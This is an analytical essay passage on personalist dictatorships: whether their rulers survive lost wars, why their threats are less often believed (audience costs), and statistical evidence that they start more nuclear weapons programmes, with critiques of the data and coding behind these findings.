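In her earlier work, Weeks reported that 12.5 per cent of the personalist leaders who lost wars left office within two years. In her later book, she reported far higher rates for leaders of other regimes than for bosses and strongmen.

The 12.5 per cent figure could describe one ruler out of eight or two out of sixteen. If it was one out of eight, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 53 per cent. If it was two out of sixteen, the range would be about 2 to 38 per cent. The figure therefore shows that personalist rulers often survive defeat, but it doesn't give a precise rate for the threshold formula.

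Measuring the effect of defeat also requires comparing how often leaders lose office after it with how often they would leave anyway. Suppose that a democratic leader has a one in four chance of leaving office in any year, and a personalist ruler a one in fifteen chance. Without any war, 44 per cent of the democrats and 13 per cent of the personalist rulers would be gone within two years. A wide gap between the two groups could therefore appear after defeats even if defeat had no effect. On these figures, a rate of 12.5 per cent after defeat would mean that losing a war did not raise a personalist ruler's risk of losing office, which is what Weeks claims.

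Studies disagree on that question. Debs and Goemans concluded in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010) that a democratic leader's time in office depends less on how a war ends than a dictator's does. In 2004 Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza had found that even victory did not significantly lengthen leaders' time in office. Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush both lost elections soon after winning wars, because voters were thinking about the domestic economy. If a dictator's tenure depends more on the outcome of wars, Weeks's account of dictators who can safely lose them seems doubtful.

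### Blame for the war

In *War outcomes and leader tenure* (2016), Sarah Croco and Weeks offered a way to reconcile these results. They argued that earlier research had ignored whether people hold the leader responsible for entering the war and whether anyone can remove him. Researchers usually count a leader as responsible, or culpable, if he was in office when the war began, or if he took over during the war and has political ties to the leader who began it. Richard Nixon, who inherited the Vietnam War from a president of the other party, was not culpable in this sense.

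The outcome of a war affected how long culpable democratic leaders and culpable dictators who were vulnerable to removal stayed in office. It made no difference to less vulnerable dictators, whether they were culpable or not.

Grouping leaders who started their wars with leaders who inherited them can hide the effect of defeat. Suppose 20 democratic leaders lose wars, and 40 per cent of democratic leaders would have left office in the same period anyway. Ten of the 20 started their wars, and seven of them lose office. The other ten inherited theirs, and four of them lose office. Overall, 55 per cent lose office, 15 points above the normal rate, but among those who started their wars the figure is 70 per cent, 30 points above it. Averaging dictators causes the same problem, because a single figure for juntas, machines and bosses describes none of them.

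This is better evidence for Weeks's theory than the 12.5 per cent figure, because it compares leaders who lost with leaders who did not. It still relies on judgments about which dictators were vulnerable, and hindsight can bias those judgments, as it can the measures of personal rule.

Responsibility for starting a war might also protect a leader from the people closest to him. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, argued that senior members of a regime hesitate to replace a leader who began a war that is going badly, because they backed his decision and whoever replaces him takes on the blame. She expected the danger to come from middle- and low-ranking officers, who do the fighting. This challenges the theory that senior colleagues punish the leader in machines, though wars between states may work differently. In Argentina, senior officers removed Galtieri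 even though they had supported the invasion of the Falklands.

### Prison, exile and death

A leader's fate after losing office depends largely on how he lost it. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that about 8 per cent of leaders who left office by regular means, such as an election, suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 per cent of those removed by irregular means, such as a coup. He also found that international conflict significantly changes the risk of irregular removal but hardly changes the risk of regular removal.

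These figures allow a rough check on whether fear should make a personalist ruler cautious. If he has a 12.5 per cent chance of losing office after a defeat, and would lose it irregularly, his chance of exile, prison or death is about 10 per cent. For a democratic leader with a 60 per cent chance of losing an election, the chance of one of these fates is about 5 per cent. The personalist ruler is therefore much less likely to lose office but about twice as likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed. As Weeks replied, however, he is in danger even in peacetime, so his caution should depend on how much he thinks defeat adds to that danger.

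Goemans expected defeat to encourage coups because it discredits the leader and threatens officers with reforms that would end their careers. The restrictions that weaken a ruler's army also make such a coup harder to organise, so they may make him both more likely to lose a war and more likely to survive defeat. If so, they explain part of the link between the two, and the personalist rulers who fear their armies most should lose the most wars and be the most likely to survive defeat.

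The dispute over what Galtieri had to fear also concerned punishment after losing office. In his review of Weeks's book, Goemans counted 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982. About 60 per cent left by regular means, and only a tenth of those were punished, all by exile. Another 38 per cent left irregularly, and 76 per cent of them faced severe punishment. Goemans therefore thought it plausible that Galtieri invaded the Falklands because he feared what would happen to him if the navy's commander turned against him.

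Weeks answered that officers who removed the leaders of juntas in Argentina and similar neighbouring countries had typically not punished them severely. Galtieri did go to prison for invading the Falkland Islands, but only after democracy returned. Her comparison is closer to his situation, because Goemans's figure includes elected presidents whom officers overthrew, and their fate is weak evidence of what a general could expect from other generals.

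Foreign armies can also punish a defeated ruler, even one who has made himself safe from his own colleagues. Goemans thinks Idi Amin invaded Tanzania mainly to deal with mutinous soldiers. Tanzanian troops drove him out of Kampala in April 1979.

Leaders who expect a harsh fate after a defeat may also refuse to stop fighting. Goemans earlier used this to explain why the German and Russian governments continued the First World War after they realised they were losing. A personalist ruler who is confident of surviving a defeat has less reason to keep fighting, so he may start wars more readily than other leaders and give them up sooner.

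## Whether threats from dictatorships are believed

A ruler who can stay in power after losing a war can presumably do the same after a failed bluff, so foreign governments may doubt his threats. If they do, he may have to fight for things that another leader could get with a threat.

### How a penalty makes a threat believable

The political scientist James Fearon set out the idea of audience costs in 1994. These are the penalties a leader faces at home for making a public threat and then backing down. A government that demands something has an incentive to exaggerate its willingness to fight, so other governments discount what it tells them. Audience costs make public threats more informative because they give leaders who don't intend to fight a reason to keep quiet, so a larger share of the leaders who do make threats are serious.

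Suppose that 100 rulers each want an island that belongs to a neighbour. Only 30 would fight for it, but the neighbours can't tell which ones. A neighbour loses 4 by giving up the island and 8 by going to war, so it gives in only if it thinks the chance of war is above 50 per cent. If there is no penalty for bluffing, all 100 rulers make the threat. Each neighbour puts the chance of war at 30 per cent and refuses. Seventy rulers back down and 30 go to war.

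Now suppose that the island is worth 10 to a ruler, and that a ruler who threatens and then backs down loses 10 at home. Bluffing then breaks even if neighbours give in half the time. In theory, 30 of the 70 rulers who are unwilling to fight will bluff. Half of the 60 threats are then serious, so neighbours are indifferent between giving in and refusing, and half of them give in. If more rulers bluffed, neighbours would refuse more often and bluffers would lose more than they gained on average. Of the 30 serious rulers, 15 get the island without a war and 15 fight. The penalty halves the number of wars without changing how willing the rulers are to fight.

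The example assumes that the bluffers would lose more than 10 by fighting. A ruler who would lose only 8 would rather fight than accept the penalty, so audience costs can also push a leader into a war he didn't want.

### Which dictators can be punished

Most scholars who took up Fearon's idea assumed that democracies make more believable threats, because voters, unlike a dictator's subjects, can punish a leader who backs down. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks replied that in a dictatorship the ruler's colleagues matter most. She argued that his threats are more credible if those colleagues can act together against him and would benefit from doing so, if they mind him backing down after a threat more than conceding without making one, and if foreign governments can see that he is at risk.

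Officials find it hard to act together against a ruler because anyone who moves alone will probably be destroyed. Weeks compares the problem to a stag hunt, a game in which the hunters catch a stag only if they all take part, and anyone who hunts it alone would have done better chasing rabbits. Officials who can talk safely can solve this problem, so it matters who controls the secret police. The men who removed Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB, which he didn't control, and nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards. Kim Il Sung, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and he gave powerful jobs to his relatives, who would have fallen with him.

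Weeks argued that generals and party officials have at least as much reason as voters to object when a leader backs down from a threat, because a failed bluff makes the country's later threats less believable and suggests that the leader is incompetent.

Foreign governments need to know that a politburo can dismiss the leader, even if they don't know what it thinks about a particular crisis. The London *Times* reported on Khrushchev's domestic troubles before and after the Cuban missile crisis. In a new democracy, or a dictatorship that has just changed its institutions, outsiders don't yet know who can remove whom. Weeks therefore expected other states to doubt threats from these governments too. An explanation based only on the aggressiveness of dictators wouldn't predict this.

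### How targets responded

Weeks examined 1,582 militarized disputes between 1946 and 1999 and recorded whether the target responded militarily. A target that believes a threat should be more likely to hold back. Kenneth Schultz had already used this measure to show that states resist threats from democracies less often than threats from other challengers. Weeks repeated his test but separated the dictatorships by type, using Geddes's labels, and controlled for the military balance, shared borders, alliances and the issue in dispute. The table gives her estimates for a typical dispute over another state's policy.

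| Government that starts the dispute | Chance that the target responds militarily |
| --- | --- |
| Democracy | 27% |
| Party regime | 27% |
| Monarchy in which the royal family shares power | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Targets were about 1.8 times as likely to resist a threat from a personalist regime as one from a democracy or a party regime. They were almost as likely to resist new democracies, which fits the argument about what outsiders can see. The result for military regimes is less clear than summaries of the article tend to suggest. The estimate for these regimes was not significantly different from the one for democracies, but it lies almost exactly halfway between those for democracies and personalist regimes.

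The gap between personalist regimes and democracies remained when Weeks left out countries with many disputes, such as the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea, and when she controlled for the target's type of government. A country's score on the Polity index did not predict how often targets resisted it, so the gap was not simply a result of personalist regimes being less democratic than other dictatorships.

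A neighbour might also resist because it knows the ruler has weakened his own army for fear of a coup. Weeks considered this and found that among other kinds of challenger, greater military strength didn't make targets less likely to resist. But her measure of strength reflects mainly size and resources, and a neighbour may know that an army like Saddam's fights badly for its size.

A target may also believe a threat and resist anyway. Giving in makes sense only if the ruler will then stop making demands, and nobody at home can hold a personalist ruler to his word. If neighbours expect another demand, they will resist him more often even when they are sure he would fight. Weeks's data can't separate this explanation from audience costs, because both predict more resistance.

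### Disputes without threats

Many militarized disputes involve no threat, because a dispute can start when a patrol fires across a border or a navy seizes a fishing boat without demanding anything. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, examined the data sets that scholars had used as evidence that democracies make more effective threats. They found few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind.

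They also objected to how researchers had measured success. A target that makes no military response may have given in, or it may have ignored a challenger it didn't take seriously. The measure can also count a successful threat as a failure. Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American spy plane in October 1962, which counts as resistance, but Khrushchev then withdrew the missiles.

Sechser's data set contains 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. In these cases, democracies' threats worked no more often than those of other states.

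The criticism of the data also applies to Weeks, who used the same disputes and the same measure of resistance. But the finding about democracies doesn't contradict hers, because she also argued that they have no advantage over most dictatorships. Comparing democracies with all dictatorships is a poor way to find out whether personalist regimes' threats succeed less often. Suppose personalist regimes make a third of all threats by dictatorships and succeed 20 per cent of the time, while all other regimes succeed 40 per cent of the time. Dictatorships as a group would then succeed about 33 per cent of the time. If 60 of the 210 threats came from democracies, a standard test would detect the difference between democracies and dictatorships only about one time in seven.

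Random errors in the dispute data would usually make differences between regimes look smaller, so they don't easily explain why personalist regimes met more resistance. The bigger worry is that these regimes have different kinds of disputes. Soldiers on a tense border will return fire whether or not their government believes a threat. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) made a related argument about democracies, which rarely have disputes over territory and can therefore choose the crises in which they make threats. They concluded that tests that ignore this are likely to be biased. Weeks controlled for the issue in dispute, which reduces the problem but can't capture how bitter a particular quarrel was.

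### Whether anyone punishes a retreat

Some scholars doubt that audience costs matter much in any country. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually keep their threats vague so that they can retreat, and that the public cares more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. Marc Trachtenberg looked at about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them.

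Defenders of the theory reply that historians should expect to find few punished leaders, because a leader who fears the penalty will avoid bluffing, just as 40 of the 70 unserious rulers in the example said nothing. Schultz made this point in 2001. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since the historical record would look much the same if leaders who bluffed were rarely punished.

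Khrushchev's fall shows how ambiguous that record can be. His colleagues held the retreat from Cuba against him, but they waited two years to remove him, and by then they were also angry about agriculture, his constant reorganisations and his treatment of them.

Survey experiments avoid the problem by asking people to judge a leader in an imaginary crisis. In a 2007 experiment by Michael Tomz, Americans disapproved more strongly of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger later showed that part of this disapproval comes from people who dislike a leader threatening force at all. Experiments like Tomz's therefore probably overstate how much people mind inconsistency.

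### Survey experiments in China

Researchers have run similar experiments in China. They randomly assign people to read different versions of a story about a dispute, then compare how much each group approves of the government. Because the assignment is random, a difference in approval should come from the story.

Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), surveyed people using two scenarios, one a hypothetical dispute and the other a version that reminded them of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carries out. Approval also rose when official messages presented restraint now as a way to succeed later. A government that controls the news can therefore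 reduce public disapproval when it backs down, and if foreigners know this, they should find its threats less believable.

Grievances against other countries seem harder for leaders to manage. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act toughly, whether the provocation was real, exaggerated or hypothetical.

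In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Johnston studied how a Chinese leader could make concessions without losing support. In 2015 they presented respondents with an imaginary conflict with Japan and tested five ways of backing down. Compared with a concession with no explanation, approval was higher if the leader promised economic sanctions in place of force, invoked China's peaceful identity, said conflict would harm the country's development or accepted United Nations mediation. It was lower only if he gave way to American military threats, with the largest drop among nationalists and hawks. An American threat meant to encourage the leader to back down could therefore make doing so more politically damaging for him, much like the penalty that pushes a ruler to fight in the island example.

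These experiments are evidence about only one part of Weeks's argument. They show that ordinary people in a dictatorship dislike some kinds of retreat, but the people who could remove a Chinese leader are senior party officials and generals, who are almost absent from a random sample of citizens. People may also hide their criticism of the government. If they do so equally in every experimental group, the groups can still be compared, but if nearly everyone claims to approve, a real difference may be too small to detect.

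Limited evidence suggests that elite opinion may be more hawkish than public opinion. Weiss compared five Chinese surveys from 1998 to 2016, two of which together reached nearly 2,600 urban adults and 358 members of the elite, and found the elite respondents more inclined to favour investing in military strength. That doesn't mean they would punish a leader for backing down. Surveys of Beijing residents between 1998 and 2015, publicised by the Rising Powers Initiative at George Washington University, show no general rise in popular nationalism. China's tougher behaviour at sea in those years may therefore have had more to do with elite opinion or the preferences of its top leaders.

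Public anger can still affect foreign governments if they think it constrains the leader. Weiss (2013) argues that the Chinese government signals resolve by allowing nationalist protests, which could turn against it, and signals flexibility by stopping them. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that a wave of online anger helped China deter Philippine resistance when China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, in 2012. In this account, the anger drew attention to China's threat, while the state's visible control over the anger reassured the Philippines that China would hold back if it got its way.

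Publicity doesn't always make foreigners give in. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 experts in nine countries about an imaginary crisis. At first, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. After reading about Chinese public opinion, experts in the United States, Britain and Australia were more likely than those in the other six countries to raise their estimate of China's resolve. But China's publicity more often pushed experts toward approving a military response than toward caution.

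### Fighting to be believed

If neighbours do doubt personalist rulers' threats, personal rule can lead to conflict even if the ruler isn't ambitious, misinformed or unworried about defeat. In the island example, the same 30 serious rulers fight 30 wars when bluffing carries no penalty and 15 when it carries a heavy one.

In Weeks's main analysis, the odds that a boss starts a dispute were 2.3 times a democracy's, and with fixed effects they were about 1.35 times. If targets also resist him 1.8 times as often, disputes in which both sides take military action would be roughly 2.4 to 4 times as common for him as for a democracy. This is probably an upper limit, since it attributes all of the extra resistance to personal rule. It also combines two studies that sort regimes differently.

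A ruler whose threats don't work also has less reason to make them, so he might start fewer disputes. Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco tried to work out which effect is larger in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018). They estimated audience costs from how states behave in disputes, without assuming that these costs depend on regime type. They concluded that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful, partly by discouraging other states from starting disputes. That could help explain why Peceny and Butler found that personalist regimes are unusually common targets, since a neighbour that doubts a ruler's threats will also doubt his promise to hit back.

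In July 1990, before invading Kuwait, Saddam moved troops to the border while demanding money, and many Arab and American officials thought he was bluffing. He may have welcomed their doubts, since Kuwait would have had time to prepare and ask for help if it had believed him.

A ruler whose threats are doubted can also try to gain credibility with a limited attack instead of a war. North Korea had threatened the South for decades when it shelled the island of Yeonpyeong in November 2010, killing four people. Such an attack makes the next threat more believable, with much less risk than an invasion. If most doubted rulers do this, the extra conflict will appear mainly as small disputes, although any of them could escalate.

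## Statistical studies of who seeks nuclear weapons

A ruler whose threats nobody believes could also seek a nuclear weapon to be taken seriously. Personalist regimes seem to begin nuclear weapons programmes two to three times as often as other governments. But that estimate is based on only 15 to 17 programmes, and reclassifying two of them could remove most of the difference. Some figures in this research are much larger because they reflect how long programmes lasted as well as how often they began.

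### Why earlier studies found no difference

The early agreement that regime type hardly mattered came largely from studies that scored countries by how democratic they were. In 2004 Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that a country's Polity score had no clear effect on whether its government explored or actively pursued nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke's 2007 study had similar results.

According to an updated version of Singh and Way's dates, 17 countries began to pursue nuclear weapons between 1946 and 2009. Five were then established democracies: Britain, France, Israel, India and Australia. If democracies accounted for about a third of all country-years, we would expect five or six of the 17 to be democracies by chance.

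Scholars also disagreed about whether democracy makes a state more or less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Some expected democracies to hold back because they trust one another, their citizens can campaign against nuclear weapons, and a small group of officials and scientists finds it harder to run a secret programme. Others expected elected leaders to seek a bomb to please nationalist voters, since nuclear weapons have often been popular in India, Pakistan and France. Both effects could exist and cancel each other out.

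### Years spent pursuing a bomb

Way and Weeks replaced the democracy score with a yes-or-no marker for personalist rule. They took it from Weeks's index up to 1999 and from Joseph Wright's update of Geddes's labels after that. Their data cover 1946 to 2009 and exclude a country once it has a bomb. They preferred controls that personalist rule is unlikely to change, such as the number of a country's neighbours.

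Historians disagree about when some programmes began, and even whether they existed, so the main tests use two lists of dates. The table shows some of the disagreements.

| Country | Singh and Way, updated | Jo and Gartzke | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libya | 1970–2003 | No programme | Gaddafi's 34 years of pursuit count on one list only |
| Egypt | 1965–1974 | No programme | Nasser is on one list only |
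| Iraq | From 1982 | From 1973 | Saddam did not become president until 1979 |
| Iran | From 1985 | From 1974 | The shah ruled in 1974, Khomeini in 1985 |
| Romania | Explored only | 1981–1989 | Ceauşescu is on one list only |
| Sweden | Explored only | 1946–1969 | A democracy gains 24 years of pursuit on one list |

By Singh and Way's dates, personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of their years, about three times the 2.1 per cent for all other regimes. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, the figure was 5.4 per cent, about twice the 2.7 per cent for other regimes. Libya and Sweden help to explain why the gap is wider with Singh and Way's dates.

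The number of years spent pursuing nuclear weapons depends on both how often governments start programmes and how long they take to finish or give up. Suppose personalist regimes and all other regimes each have 1,000 regime-years and start five programmes. If each programme lasts 18 years in the personalist regimes and 6 in the others, the personalist regimes will spend 9 per cent of their years pursuing a bomb and the others 3 per cent. The personalist regimes would appear three times as keen, although both groups started programmes equally often.

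Personalist programmes have tended to last a long time. Singh and Way's list contains 246 country-years of pursuit between 1946 and 2009, and Libya and North Korea account for 60 of them, or nearly a quarter. Way and Weeks tried dropping each of these countries separately, as well as Iraq and Iran, and the result held each time. They did not report dropping two or more at once.

They also tried counting years in which a country already had the bomb, to give credit to governments that got it quickly. The estimate fell only a little. But this adds a row for every year Britain has had nuclear weapons since 1952, so it measures how long countries have had the bomb more than how willing they were to get it.

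### Counting programme starts

Willingness is better tested without counting how long a programme lasted, so Way and Weeks also estimated hazard ratios for starting one. The table shows these beside the odds ratios for having a programme in a given year, most of which I converted from their coefficients. Each row adds a change to the row above.

| Model | Odds of pursuing, Singh and Way | Odds of pursuing, Jo and Gartzke | Rate of starting, Singh and Way | Rate of starting, Jo and Gartzke |
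| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 11 | 25 | 2.49 | 2.39 |
| Military and industrial capacity included | 11 | 26 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Income per head included | 5.4 | 6.0 | 3.02 | 3.12 |
| Smallest economies left out | 4.95 | 6.11 | 3.04 | 3.20 |

The odds ratios fall by half or more when the model includes income. Way and Weeks found that income itself explained almost none of this drop. Their income data are missing after 2000, so the model leaves out almost a decade in which Libya and North Korea were still working on a bomb. The missing years do not lower the hazard ratios, because no programme on either list began after 1985. The largest odds ratios therefore depend heavily on a few long programmes, and the hazard ratios of about 2.4 to 3.2 are a better guide to who decides to seek a bomb.

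These hazard ratios are less certain than a figure like 2.49 suggests. They rest on only 17 starts in Singh and Way's list and 15 in Jo and Gartzke's data. The plausible range around 2.49 runs from about 0.9, which would mean roughly no difference, to 6.7. Four of the eight ratios are significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the other four only at the 10 per cent level.

Small coding decisions can also change the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that personalist regimes account for a quarter of all country-years and 8 of the 17 programme starts. They then start programmes at about 2.7 times the rate of other regimes, or (8/25) ÷ (9/75). If both groups were equally likely to start programmes, personalist regimes would account for eight or more of the 17 starts about 4 per cent of the time. If two of the eight were recoded as belonging to other regimes, the ratio would fall to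 1.6, and personalist regimes would account for six or more starts by chance about 23 per cent of the time. Recoding two starts in the other direction would raise the ratio to 4.3.

In several of the countries that did start a nuclear weapons programme, it is debatable whether the regime was personalist at the time. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto began Pakistan's programme in 1972, when he had an electoral following and, for some months, martial-law powers. In 1970, Gaddafi was a young officer leading the twelve-man council that had seized power in Libya the year before, so a coder could question whether he was already beyond its control. Way and Weeks do not code Iran under Khomeini as personalist, though they acknowledge that many scholars would. Their finding would be stronger if Iran were reclassified as personalist and weaker if Libya were reclassified as non-personalist.

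The two lists give similar hazard ratios even though Libya and Egypt are on one and Romania and Yugoslavia are on the other. This is only partly reassuring, because the lists share most of the other cases and both estimates rely on the same judgments about who was a personalist ruler.

Comparing each country with itself over time produced an even larger estimate, whereas the same comparison made the estimates much smaller in Weeks's study of disputes. Lasting features of a country may explain less of its interest in nuclear weapons than of its disputes. But a few cases could also produce a very large estimate, because the comparison uses only countries that pursued nuclear weapons in some years and not in others, which leaves 771 country-years on Singh and Way's dates. Libya, for example, fits the theory very well because it was a monarchy without a programme until 1969 and had one for almost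 all of Gaddafi's rule.

Way and Weeks found that non-personalist autocracies had somewhat higher odds of pursuing a bomb than democracies, but the difference was not significant. Personalist regimes differed significantly from both. Their 2014 article kept the main conclusion of their earlier draft, whichever dates are used.

### Starting more programmes and finishing fewer

Other research suggests that personalist rulers are worse at building a bomb once they have decided to. Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery studied what they call neo-patrimonial states, in which officials hold their posts as personal favours and the administration works badly. They argued that such states take much longer to complete a nuclear programme and may never finish. Montgomery also suggested that foreign help could slow a programme down.

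Personalist and neo-patrimonial regimes overlap but are not the same. Stalin, who had a bomb by 1949, had a working bureaucracy and many good scientists, while Gaddafi had little of either. Way and Weeks expected personalist rulers to be inefficient at building nuclear weapons for the same reasons that they weaken their armies, and saw no conflict between this and their finding that such rulers are more likely to seek those weapons.

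*Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, an article by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer for the Stanford research centre CISAC, describes personalist dictators as more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, less likely to get them and potentially more dangerous if they succeed. She based her account on Iraq, which came close to a breakthrough before the 1991 Gulf War, and on Libya, which did not. The political scientists Vipin Narang and Scott Sagan have also warned about a nuclear age in which personalist dictators have more of the weapons. Very few such rulers have ever had nuclear weapons, so there is much less evidence for the claim that getting them makes these rulers more dangerous than for the claim that they start more programmes.

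By a rough count from Singh and Way's dates, seven of the 17 programmes began under rulers who could reasonably be called personalist: Mao Zedong, Gamal Abdel Nasser, Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan, Park Chung Hee in South Korea, Gaddafi, Kim Il Sung and Saddam. Two of the seven, China's and North Korea's, produced a bomb. Six of the other ten did: those of Britain, France, Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa. The difference is large, but if type of government had no effect on success, a split at least this unfavourable to the personalist group would still occur about one time in five.

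The five failures don't all show incompetence either. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for protection, and it put heavy pressure on them to stop. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's later effort. Slow progress doesn't always mean a programme was badly run. India took 24 years on this list because its governments repeatedly put off the decision to build an arsenal.

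Personalist rulers could also have a low success rate because they are willing to start programmes that are less likely to succeed. Suppose there are 20 personalist rulers and 20 other governments, and in each group the chances of completing a bomb are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the other governments start a programme only when their chance is above 0.5, ten start and on average 7.5 succeed. If the personalist rulers start when their chance is above 0.2, 16 start and on average 9.6 succeed. The personalist rulers are no worse at building bombs and more of them succeed, but their programmes fail more often (40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent).

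In the rough count, personalist rulers were less likely to get a bomb once they had started a programme, but not less likely overall. They began two of the eight programmes that succeeded, which is in line with their share of country-years, a quarter in the invented figures. On those figures, a government worried about proliferation would see more programmes and more failures from personalist regimes, but about the usual number of bombs.

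### Other predictors

Mark Bell, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, made the broadest criticism of this literature in 2016. He took many factors that earlier studies had proposed as causes of proliferation and checked whether their effects survived when he changed the other variables in the model. He also tested how well models predicted cases not used to estimate them. He concluded that existing explanations were mostly fragile and predicted poorly.

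A factor can have a real effect and still be of little use for prediction. If the 17 starts are spread over about 7,500 country-years, the invented shares above imply one start in about every 230 years of personalist rule and one in about every 625 years of other government. Someone who forecast each year that every personalist regime would start a programme would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. The more serious problem for Way and Weeks is that their result is fragile. It survives many changes to their own model, but researchers have proposed dozens of predictors for only a few starts, so some will fit the record by luck.

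A leader's past is one of the main competing predictors. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) analysed 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 and found that former rebels were 542 per cent more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons (about 6.4 times as likely). It counts anyone who has tried to overthrow a government as a rebel, so the category includes Park, who led a coup in 1961, as well as guerrilla commanders like Mao.

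They argue that former rebels not only distrust allies but also accept more risk. People who became prominent in a rebellion usually chose the danger, and those who won learned that gambles other people thought hopeless could succeed. Mao's victory in the Chinese civil war made him confident that he could achieve things outsiders considered too risky. In 1958 he told colleagues that other countries would not think China's words carried weight unless it had the bomb.

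Fuhrmann and Horowitz tried to rule out the possibility that countries likely to produce rebel leaders are also likely to want a bomb. They controlled for civil war, regime type and whether the leader took office irregularly, and they also compared countries with themselves over time. The result held, including when they excluded Charles de Gaulle, whom they count as a rebel. However, their sample of more than a thousand leaders includes only a small number of nuclear programmes, which provide most of the information.

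The rebel and personalist explanations are hard to separate because all seven personalist rulers in the rough count had taken up arms against a government. The useful cases are former rebels whom others could restrain, such as de Gaulle, and personalist rulers who never rebelled, such as Kim Jong Il. But France had already begun its programme when de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, and Kim inherited both power and North Korea's programme from his father. Fuhrmann illustrated the rebel effect with Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads left on its territory. He thought a former rebel would have been much less likely to do so.

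Where leaders studied may also matter. Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues (2024), in *Who Pursues the Bomb?*, looked at leaders between 1945 and 2000. In general, those who had studied in the West were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but those who had studied in a Western nuclear power were more likely to. The proposed reason is that students in countries such as the United States see the benefits of nuclear weapons at first hand and meet less public disapproval of them. Bhutto, who studied at Berkeley and Oxford, fits that pattern. Because the same few nuclear programmes can support explanations based on personal rule, rebellion or foreign study, statistics alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

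In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen compared East Asia with the Middle East and argued that rulers who stay in power by promoting trade and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons, because sanctions and regional tension would hurt their supporters. Rulers who rely on protected industries and state spending have less to lose and can use the bomb to stir up nationalism.

Her argument helps explain cases that personal rule alone doesn't. Park in South Korea and Chiang in Taiwan both dominated their governments, but they led exporting economies that relied on American markets, and both countries gave up their programmes. North Korea and Libya were far more closed to trade with the West and continued for decades. Yet South Korea and Taiwan were already pursuing exports when they began their programmes, so economic strategy seems to explain who stops better than who starts. The two explanations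 may also be connected, since a ruler whom nobody can remove may choose a closed economy because independent exporters could become a threat to him.

### States that could build a bomb

Nuclear latency means having part or all of the ability to build nuclear weapons, usually a plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium. Nearly thirty states have reached this stage, and only nine or ten have gone on to acquire a bomb. Studying latency therefore gives researchers more cases, but reaching it does not mean a state has decided to build a bomb.

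*When personalism matters* (*Cooperation and Conflict*, online May 2024, in print March 2026) connects latency to research on both nuclear weapons and conflict. Earlier studies disagreed on whether latent states start more disputes. The article's explanation is that latency makes a ruler bolder, because he expects others to hesitate before attacking a country that could soon have a bomb, and that this matters most where nobody can restrain him.

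The first comparison was between latent and other states, using directed dyad-years from 1945 to 2000. Latent states had about a 0.021 per cent chance of starting a dispute with a given country in a given year, compared with 0.015 per cent for other states, an increase of about 40 per cent. Other states were also less likely to start disputes with latent states. In a second comparison, personalist regimes had about a 9.9 per cent chance of being latent in a given year, compared with 5.3 per cent for other regimes. This second comparison has the same weakness as counting years of pursuit, because a government that keeps an enrichment plant running for decades adds far more to the total than one that soon closes it.

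The main test was whether the effect of latency on starting disputes grew with the ruler's score on Weeks's index. It did, including when the author compared each pair of countries only with itself. But the effect was distinguishable from zero only for scores above about 0.66, and only at the 10 per cent level. In one of the additional checks, it narrowly missed that level. Most rulers score close to 0 or 1, so there is little information about those in between.

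The result could mean that personalist rulers become bolder as they get nearer to a bomb, or that rulers who expect to fight are more likely to build enrichment plants. Iraq was both latent and personalist, and Saddam attacked Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990. Few other personalist regimes had such plants before 2000, so one or two belligerent governments could account for much of the estimate. The finding that latent states are attacked less often may be more useful for understanding the nuclear record. If an unfinished programme already gives some protection, a ruler might keep it going for decades without completing a weapon. He would then look incompetent in the statistics even though the programme was serving his purpose.

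## Whether personal rule causes the risk-taking

Personalist regimes start more disputes and more nuclear programmes than most other governments, but personal rule may not be the reason. Conflict could help rulers concentrate power. The men who build these regimes might have been dangerous in any office. Foreign governments that wanted to remove a dictator may have started some of the disputes attributed to him. Comparing each country only with itself over time doesn't settle any of these questions.

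### Conflict as a cause of personal rule

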